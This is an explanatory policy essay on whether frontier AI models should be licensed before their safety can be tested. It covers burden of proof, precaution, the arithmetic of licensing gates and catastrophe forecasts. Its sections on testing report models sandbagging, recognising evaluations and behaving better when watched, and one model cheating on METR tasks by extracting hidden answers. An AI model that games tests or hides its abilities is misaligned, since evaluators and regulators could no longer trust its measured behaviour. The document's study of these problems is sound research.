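# Licensing Frontier AI Before Its Safety Can Be Tested: The Precautionary Case and Its Critics

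## What a licensing gate is and what safety tests cannot yet show

Governments require companies to get permission before they sell a new medicine, start up a nuclear reactor or carry passengers in a new type of aircraft. Since 2023, some researchers and legislators have wanted companies to need a public authority's permission before releasing a frontier AI model, or in some versions before training one. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a handful of companies train at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars each. Supporters of licensing fear that a capable enough model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could escape its operators' control, and that nobody could repair the damage.

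AI regulators have no equivalent of the clinical trials that a medicines regulator can require. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, and that reliable testing before release has become harder since the start of 2025. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Supporters of licensing stress the harm of waiting, because a catastrophe leaves no room for correction. Critics answer that an authority without a valid test can only approve or refuse licences arbitrarily.

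### Gates, stop powers and review windows

The proposed rules differ most in what happens if the authority does nothing. Suppose a developer notifies an agency of a new model in March, and by June the agency, short of staff, has not replied. Under a licensing gate, the developer may not release the model until the authority approves it. Under a stop power, the developer may release it unless an authority or a court forbids it. A review window gives the government a set period before release to examine the model. When that period ends, the developer may release the model unless the law also lets the reviewers refuse and they have done so.

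A statute's name does not reliably show which of these a country has. A law that requires "approval" but treats an application as granted if the agency does not respond within 90 days works as a stop power with a waiting period. A review window that the agency can extend as often as it likes comes close to a gate. If an agency has too few experts to reach decisions, models stay blocked under a gate but go through under a stop power.

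### What an authority can license

A licence can attach to a developer, a training run, the use of a model inside the company that made it, or a release to the public. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, notes that the law could require separate licences for assembling a large computing cluster, training a model on it and deploying the result. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The law could instead require a single licence that the developer must keep in good standing through all three stages, or a release licence with conditions on how the model was trained.

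A licence required only for release comes late. Smith argues that a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before any regulator had looked at it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), adds that a company may discover only through its own testing that it has made a dangerous model, which by then can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. Internal use raises a related problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, observes that companies often use their newest systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this than about how they decide on releases.

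### Burden of proof and the two errors

The party with the burden of proof must produce evidence and loses if the evidence does not settle the question. A statute can decide separately who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and who loses if it is inconclusive. The last choice matters most when tests are weak, because weak tests often give inconclusive results. Such a result keeps a model off the market if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but allows its release if the government has to show that it is dangerous.

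A licensing gate usually places the burden of proof on the developer, though it need not. A legislature could forbid release without approval but require the authority to grant approval unless it can document a danger. The developer would have to wait for a decision, and would be approved whenever the evidence was inconclusive.

A safety case, which engineers in nuclear power and aviation already use, is a developer's reasoned argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the system is assumed to be unsafe unless someone argues convincingly otherwise, which puts the whole burden on the developer. The standard of proof can be demanding. In their sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event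 that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more.

Developers have already had to decide whether to release models when safety tests are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

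A licensing authority can err by approving a dangerous model or by refusing a safe one. If it had a validated test, meaning one with a record of predicting the harm in question, it could estimate how often it would make each error and set its bar for approval accordingly. Without such a test it cannot, and it will learn slowly from experience. A refused model is never released, so nobody can observe whether it would have been harmless, and an approved model that could help a poisoner may not have been used by one yet.

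### Why a test can find a danger and cannot rule one out

A capability evaluation tests a model on tasks that stand in for dangerous work, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software, and counts how often the model succeeds. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do it with those prompts, tools and number of attempts.

Part of the problem is statistical. If a model fails in all of *n* independent attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 3/*n*. Three hundred straight failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of 1%, and lowering the limit to one in ten million would take about 30 million failures. Even that limit would hold only under the test's conditions. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) quotes a statement of 3 December 2026 in which OpenAI said it wants to know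 how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test".

Most of the problem is the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports an observation by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models, that a model that fails when given a bare question and no tools often succeeds with a better prompt and tools. Ziosi and colleagues list the usual shortfalls in testing. Evaluators may allow the model less computing time per answer than later users will, fewer attempts, or weaker supporting software. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's own evaluation gives only a lower bound on capability. In experiments, models have also underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

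The elicitation gap gives both sides of the licensing dispute an argument. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls it the best case for restricting access, because a developer who cannot bound what others will extract has reason to hedge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists. Critics can add that every model has an elicitation gap, so an authority cannot use the gap alone to decide which models to refuse. The practical answer is a safety margin. Buhl and colleagues include one in their sketch, allowing for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, after which the developer must write a new safety case. But nobody has a good method for choosing the size of the margin.

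This weakness affects the safety arguments made today. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases for current models to argue inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once a model is too capable for that argument, the developer has to argue that its safeguards hold or that the model will not use its dangerous capabilities. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to assure this reliably.

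### Models that recognise the test

Every evaluation relies on the model behaving in the test roughly as it would in use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that this assumption can fail because of "evaluation awareness", when a model recognises that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour. Some evaluation awareness may be unavoidable, since many of the risks that the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably do not yet give to models. A model with a fair idea of its usual work could therefore guess that it is being tested. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on Apollo Research's tests so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of alignment, meaning that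 the model behaves as its makers intend.

One would expect a model to behave better during a safety test than afterwards, and there is some evidence of this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

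OpenAI found the reverse. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings. They compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real situations, drawn from anonymised logs of the company's programming tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. The models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, but their success depended on which test they thought they were taking. Attempts that guessed the purpose correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time. Attempts that mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious planted instructions, where ignoring a piece of text can be the right answer, succeeded 22.8% of the time. The researchers caution that their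 matching of tests to real cases is approximate and that six models are few.

An authority relying on OpenAI's warnings test would lean towards false refusals, and one relying on a test that Fable 5.2 had spotted would lean towards false approvals. An authority could correct for either bias if it knew the direction in advance. There is also evidence that the effect is small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. That finding may not hold for newer models. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 is the first model whose cheating responds to such a line, and OpenAI says the ability to spot tests grows with each generation.

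### From a score to a harm

Even if an evaluator measured a capability exactly, the authority would still need to know how much harm follows from it, and Ziosi and colleagues find the largest gaps here. Evaluations measure what a model can do, they write, but developers have little guidance on how to turn the results into an estimate of risk. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier developers mostly substitute capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra precautions, for estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm. These thresholds vary from company to company and often leave out any margin for error. Risk modelling, which traces step by step how a capability would lead to an injury or a loss, is routine for reactors but only beginning for AI. For some dangers, such as loss of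 control, there are no relevant historical data to use in the models.

Scores are also unreliable for more ordinary reasons. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows that changing the format of a test can shift a model's measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models retrained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores still stayed close to those of more reliable models.

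Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers designed them for mature technologies, and a safety case cannot rule out a risk that nobody has thought of, so even a well-made one could give false comfort.

### Three results for one model

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model that METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) had to decide how to score cheating attempts, and the measured time horizon depended almost entirely on that decision.

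| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the range in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and its tasks do not give reliable readings anywhere near 270 hours. It is also unclear which row a safety authority should use. The first row describes a model that has to follow the rules, but someone worried about break-ins might count stealing a hidden answer as a skill.

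METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A supporter of licensing can take this as evidence that expert judgement is available when a test breaks down, while a critic can reply that the judgement relied on figures from the company under examination.

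METR was also reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR expects to worry more, because they may have learned to evade detection. It says that traditional testing before release cannot settle the question without deep access to a company's internal systems. METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI did not use that right, but METR asks the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

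## The precautionary argument, with numbers

METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than twenty, and a licensing authority with such a result in front of it would still have to say yes or no. Supporters of licensing want it to say no. Their reasoning, set out as numbered steps, goes like this:

1. A future frontier model could cause a catastrophe, and the chance is large enough to take seriously.
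2. Nobody could undo the catastrophe afterwards.
3. No available test can show in advance that a particular model is safe.
4. Refusing a safe model costs much less than approving a dangerous one, and the authority can reverse a refusal later.
5. So an authority that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous does better to refuse it.
6. So the law should forbid release without approval, and should make the authority refuse when the evidence is inconclusive.

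Researchers disagree widely about the chance in premise 1, so the arithmetic below treats it as an unknown.

Premise 2 fits some releases better than others. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and the company cannot take them back. A company that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can switch the model off, but this helps only if nobody has stolen the weights and the harm has not yet begun. Neither company could undo an engineered epidemic.

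Premise 3 matches the state of testing, but critics complain that it leads to arbitrary refusals. Most of the dispute is about premise 4 and whether this complaint defeats the argument.

### How much the precautionary principle requires

The argument belongs to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that began in environmental law. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

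Other texts go further than the Rio Declaration. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature states that where people do not fully understand the possible harms of activities, "the activities should not proceed". The Wingspread Declaration, written at a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls Rio's wording weak and the other two strong. He finds the weak version so sensible that he spends little time on it.

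The weak version refutes one argument against licensing, that governments must wait for proof of danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies international law to AI, uses the principle this way, objecting that opponents of regulation rely on scientific uncertainty to ignore urgent calls for it. But Rio's wording would support a reporting duty or a power to order a halt as readily as licensing. The wording also covers only cost-effective measures, and nobody can tell whether licensing is cost-effective without comparing its costs with its benefits.

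The strong version of the precautionary principle does support requiring approval before release, and drug regulation already works in a similar way. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI*, a 2024 paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration requires extensive trials before approval and leaves the burden of proof with the developer. Surveillance continues after approval because trials cannot reveal every effect of a drug. The paper argues that frameworks built on the principle suit generative AI badly and favors regulating particular applications instead.

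Persson (2016) compared influential formulations of the precautionary principle to find the ideas they share, and holds that extra precaution is justified when false negatives are worse than false positives. In licensing, a false negative is a false approval and a false positive is a false refusal. Most critics of licensing would accept that a catastrophe is worse than a missed product launch, but they would want to know how much worse, and how often each error would occur.

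### Choosing by the worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a "core precautionary principle". He took from John Rawls the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious as a general rule, since anyone who followed it would never cross a road. Gardiner therefore restricts it to decisions where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face some options with outcomes they could not accept. He also requires the feared outcome to be realistic.

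AI licensing only partly meets these conditions. Supporters can argue that nobody has reliable probabilities and that an engineered pandemic is unacceptable. The condition about gains is much harder to meet, because people who expect AI to speed up the discovery of medicines care a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Some of them would also call the deaths those medicines could have prevented unacceptable.

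Even where the conditions hold, maximin does not lead to licensing. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost $10 trillion and releasing a safe one would bring benefits worth $200 billion. The worst outcome of release is losing $10 trillion and the worst outcome of refusal is forgoing $200 billion, so maximin favours refusal. A licensing authority whose test catches 60% of dangerous models would still approve the other 40%, so its worst outcome is also a $10 trillion loss, the same as with no authority. Maximin therefore favours a ban over any licensing test that can approve a dangerous model, and improving the test makes no difference until it never misses one.

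Other philosophers doubt that precaution reduces to one rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues, against Gardiner, that a handful of precautionary practices in navigation match people's intuitions better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) keeps the emphasis on bad outcomes but grounds it in risk avoidance rather than dislike of unknown probabilities. It also develops versions that give the worst case extra but not exclusive weight and, unlike maximin, can take account of an imperfect test.

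### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) replaces the strong precautionary principle with two narrower ones. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should give something up now to keep the "option" of preventing it later. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible.

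Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, developed the idea that keeping a choice open has value. They considered decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A government that waits can still build later, but it cannot restore the land after building if it then learns that the land was precious. Waiting is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of today's expected costs and benefits would suggest. Economists call the difference quasi-option value.

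This value depends on more than caution. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its members on economic policy, lists three things that must be present: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If nobody learns anything during a one-year delay, the government has lost a year and faces the same decision. The reasoning also applies outside nature conservation. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares it with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on companies, which have a similar reason to delay an irreversible investment when waiting will resolve the uncertainty about its returns.

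### What a gate is worth

A licensing gate can be priced by comparing it with having no gate at all. Take a single model, and let p be the chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the authority's test catches it with probability s, and refusing it avoids a loss L. If it is safe, which has a chance of 1 − p, the authority wrongly refuses it with probability f, and the public loses a benefit B. In every other case the model comes out just as it would have without the gate, so the gate changes nothing. The expected gain from the gate is therefore

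gain = psL − (1 − p)fB

The formula assumes that refusing a dangerous model prevents the loss, although somebody else might release a similar one. It leaves out the cost of running the agency and of delaying the models it approves. It also treats a loss of $10 trillion as 50 times as bad as a loss of $200 billion, though a cautious government might not.

The numbers in the table are illustrative and don't come from any study. L is $10 trillion, roughly a third of annual US output, and B is $200 billion.

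| Gate | s | f | Gain per model if p = 1% | Gain per model if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every model | 1 | 1 | −$98 billion | +$310 billion |
| Informative test | 0.6 | 0.1 | +$40 billion | +$281 billion |
| Uninformative test | 0.5 | 0.5 | −$49 billion | +$155 billion |
| Misleading test | 0.1 | 0.3 | −$49 billion | −$7 billion |

With the informative test and p = 1%, the gate avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $10 trillion, or $60 billion. It gives up expected benefits of 0.99 × 0.1 × $200 billion, or about $20 billion, which leaves a gain of about $40 billion. Refusing every model at the same p avoids an expected loss of $100 billion but gives up $198 billion in expected benefits.

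Rearranging the formula shows that a gate does better than no rule when p/(1 − p) is greater than (f/s) × (B/L). With these stakes, refusing every model does better than no rule once p exceeds about 2%. Licensing with the informative test does so from about 0.3%, because the test is six times as likely to reject a dangerous model as a safe one. Above about 4.3%, refusing every model also does better than licensing with the test, because the expected harm from the 40% of dangerous models that get through exceeds the benefits lost by blocking the safe models the test would approve. Licensing with this test is therefore better than both a ban and no rule when p is between about 0.3% and 4.3%. With a weaker test (s = 0.5, f = 0.4), the range shrinks to between 1.6% and 2.3%.

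The case for refusal depends heavily on L, the cost of a catastrophe. If L is $100 trillion, refusing every model is the better choice once p reaches about 0.2%, but if L is $1 trillion, p must reach about 17%. Giving extra weight to the worst case has a similar effect to raising L. At p = 1%, releasing the model has an expected value of $98 billion. A government that treated the 1% chance of disaster as if it were 2% would value release at minus $4 billion and refuse.

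### Why an uninformative test cannot justify a gate

An uninformative test refuses safe and dangerous models equally often, so that s = f. A coin toss is an example, and so is an official who rejects every second application without reading it. Putting s in place of f turns the formula into

gain = s × [pL − (1 − p)B]

The expression in square brackets is the gain from refusing every model. If it is negative, the gate loses money, though less than a ban would. If it is positive, the gate gains, but only the fraction s of what a ban would gain. So when the test is uninformative, either a ban or no rule at all does at least as well as the gate for any value of p.

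This is a precise version of the critics' complaint about arbitrary refusals, and it does not depend on the illustrative figures. It also shows how much the burden of proof matters. If nearly every evaluation is inconclusive, putting the burden on the developer comes close to a ban, while putting it on the government comes close to having no rule at all. With L at $10 trillion and B at $200 billion, a legislature deciding where to put the burden is in effect betting on whether p is above or below 2%, and the models' test results hardly affect that decision.

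A test can also do worse than a coin toss. The misleading test in the table refuses 10% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, which could happen if dangerous models were better than safe ones at recognising an evaluation and behaving well in it. At p = 5%, using the misleading test loses $7 billion, while the coin toss gains $155 billion. Without a record of a test's past predictions, the authority could not easily tell which kind of test it had.

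Supporters of licensing can still defend their case, because the result concerns a single model, judged once, by a test of fixed quality, and each of those conditions can change.

### Time to learn

A refusal can be temporary, lasting only until better evidence arrives. Suppose that postponing a model by a year costs $20 billion in benefits if the model is safe, and let q be the chance that within that year researchers find a test that identifies dangerous models without error. At p = 1%, an authority that learns nothing by waiting should release the model, by the arithmetic above. If the test does arrive, the authority avoids an expected loss of $100 billion. The delay costs about $20 billion either way, so waiting is better than releasing the model immediately when q is above roughly 20%, even though a permanent refusal would lose $98 billion at the same p.

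This is quasi-option value applied to a model. It is probably the best answer that supporters of licensing have to the problem of the uninformative test, but it makes their case depend on q. If a law blocked models without any programme for improving the tests, q would be close to zero and the law would amount to an undeclared ban.

It also matters whether learning continues while a model is held back. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information about the consequences of development arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some learning about AI fits that assumption, since researchers can study how models recognise tests, or compare weaker models with stronger ones, while a new model stays unreleased. Other learning requires people to use the model. OpenAI's researchers, for example, could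 check their warnings test against real behaviour only because they had logs of real work. If most of what an authority needs to know comes from deployment, blocking deployment lowers q.

An obvious compromise is a limited release to a small group of vetted users, with close monitoring and a way to switch the model off. The standard theory does not apply unchanged to this case. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that some of the theory's conclusions need modification when development can take place at many levels instead of being all or nothing. For AI, the important question is whether the limited release is itself reversible. It mostly is if the model is hosted and has a few hundred users, but not if the weights are on the customers' own computers.

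### Pressure on developers to build tests

A gate might also improve the tests. If the authority refuses whatever it cannot assess, a company with billions of dollars of revenue at stake has a strong reason to pay for research on evaluation, which it might otherwise leave to others. At p = 1%, moving from the uninformative test to the informative one turns a loss of $49 billion per model into a gain of $40 billion. If refusing one model outright, at a cost of $98 billion, led developers to produce the informative test, the gains on the next three models would more than cover that cost.

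The weak point in this reasoning is that a developer wants its models approved. It therefore gains from a test with a low f, meaning one that seldom refuses safe models, but not from one with a high s, which may keep a product off the market. Without oversight, it would tend to build tests that models pass. The authority would have to measure how often a test misses dangerous models, perhaps by running it on models that researchers had deliberately trained to be dangerous or to hide their abilities. An authority able to do that would already have some of the expertise whose absence caused the problem. Pressure on developers also works only if licensing decisions depend on the evidence. Companies that expected random decisions would have no reason to improve a test, and companies that expected refusal whatever they produced would spend their money on lobbying, or move elsewhere.

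### Criteria that are not tests

An authority can set conditions other than a test score, such as requiring a developer to guard its weights against theft or to show that it can shut a model down quickly. These conditions lower the risk from dangerous models without anyone having to identify which models are dangerous. At p = 1%, the expected loss from releasing a model is $100 billion, so a security rule that removed a quarter of that risk would be worthwhile if compliance cost less than $25 billion per model.

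In the formula, a test can be any criterion that dangerous models meet more often than safe ones, such as exceeding a compute threshold. If 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones exceeded the threshold, refusing every model above it would give s = 0.6 and f = 0.1, with no evaluations needed. But without evidence that a threshold sorts models this well, these values are guesses, as they would be for an unvalidated test.

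### Precaution cuts both ways

Premise 4 treats refusal as the safe mistake. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein's main objection to the precautionary principle is that most real decisions have no safe mistake. He argues that every option carries risks, so the strong version of the principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

His plainest case is the "drug lag". A government that demands long trials protects people from badly tested medicines but also withholds good medicines from people who need them. He calls these lost gains "opportunity benefits". Regulation can also bring in a substitute risk. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and the materials that replace asbestos have their own dangers. Expensive regulation can also cause deaths simply by making people poorer. He cites estimates, without endorsing any, that one statistical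 life is lost for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost. The estimate from one of the most careful studies is $15 million. At that rate, the $200 billion lost by refusing one safe model would correspond to about 13,000 deaths. This conversion is very rough, since a product that never appears does not reduce incomes in the same way as a tax or a cleanup bill. But it does show why a defender of licensing must count the lives that licensing might cost as well as those it might save.

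For AI, the most important substitute risk is a less careful rival. If one country refuses to license a model, a developer elsewhere may reach the same capability first and take fewer precautions. To include this in the formula, let r be the chance that the same catastrophe would happen anyway through somebody else's model, so that refusal avoids only (1 − r)L. For the informative test at p = 1%, the gain falls from $40 billion to about $10 billion when r is one half, and to zero when r is about two thirds.

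The gate might also add to the danger by giving a careless rival a lead. A rise of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would cancel the whole $40 billion gain, so the gate would do net harm if it raised the chance by more than that. This objection applies mainly to foreign developers and those who evade the law, because a gate holds all companies in the same country to the same rule.

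Supporters reply that refusing a safe model is easier to reverse than licensing a dangerous one. An authority that refuses a safe model in March can approve it in September, and most of the benefits then arrive six months late, but nobody can undo a pandemic that a licensed model helped cause. Sunstein's own later work gives this reply some support, since under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle regulators should accept some losses now to keep their options open.

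But reversing a refusal brings back the danger along with the benefits. If the authority approves a model in September knowing no more than it did in March, it has only postponed the catastrophe by six months, so the reply again depends on the authority learning something in between. The harms of delay are not fully reversible either. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves in one direction. A patient who dies in June cannot benefit from a medicine that arrives the following January because the model that would have helped to find it was refused. The authority also cannot take back a lead it has given to a foreign rival.

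Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible". A choice may close off later choices, or a loss may be of a unique kind, such as the extinction of a species. Delaying a medicine is irreversible for the patient who needed it, but the government can still change its mind. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses. For a catastrophe between a delayed medicine and human extinction, such as a bad epidemic or a long failure of power grids, calling it irreversible does not settle whether it outweighs the losses from waiting. That still depends on p, L and B.

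Sunstein allows that the precautionary principle can counteract officials' short-sightedness and people's unrealistic optimism about risks they have not seen. But he would replace it with a rule that gives unlikely catastrophes careful attention and weighs them against the risks of preventing them. On that view, premise 4 is an estimate, and a supporter of licensing has to defend it with figures for the delay, the rivals and the rate of learning, just as the premise about catastrophe needs a defensible p.

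## Whether disputed estimates of catastrophe can carry the argument

With a loss of $10 trillion and a benefit of $200 billion, licensing with an informative test did better than both a ban and no rule when p, the chance that a given model is dangerous, was between about 0.3% and 4.3%. The well-known surveys ask for the chance that AI as a whole causes a catastrophe, usually before some date, which is related to p but not the same. The answers range from one in 10,000 to 70%, partly because people disagree and partly because they were answering different questions.

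### What forecasters estimated

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the longest series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues gave in October 2023. The general question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It sets no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

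AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Answers to these surveys also depend heavily on wording. The same respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but expected every occupation to be automated only by 2098. A high estimate of catastrophe also doesn't imply one policy, since 34% of respondents wanted AI development to go faster than it does now and 34% wanted it to go slower.

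The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to overcome such problems with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part over four months in 2022. Eighty were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 were experts. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The two groups still ended far apart on AI, and few participants changed their minds.

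The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs a standing panel of experts, which it questioned between 19 May and 10 June 2026. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel estimated the risk of this in a slow scenario, where AI is merely a capable assistant, and in a rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the panel's overall medians.

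| Who answered, and when | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,321 researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | 10% | Mean 18.3%; about a quarter gave 25% or more |
| FRI tournament, AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| FRI tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from about zero to 1% |
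| FRI panel, experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| FRI panel, experts, 2026 | The same, by 2050 | 2% | 1% if slow, 5% if rapid |

Some much higher estimates are for much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The panel counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which is about five times the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2025. FRI's panel estimated a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Neither figure helps a licensing authority much. With a loss of $100 billion, the informative test would justify a gate only if p exceeded 25%.

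### What the people building it have estimated

Estimates from inside the laboratories are higher still and harder to compare. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the same estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a stronger and more specific claim. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction itself at more than 10% within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

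*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's condition is unusual, and it is useful because legislators deciding whether to regulate want to know the risk without regulation.

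These people know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but they also chose this work, often because they already thought AI could be enormously powerful. Such selection can have a large effect on estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

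### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore all these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

Insurers use induction when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

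Researchers can deduce the chance of a catastrophe when they have a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, though nobody has recorded one, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and can calculate what a large one would do. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.

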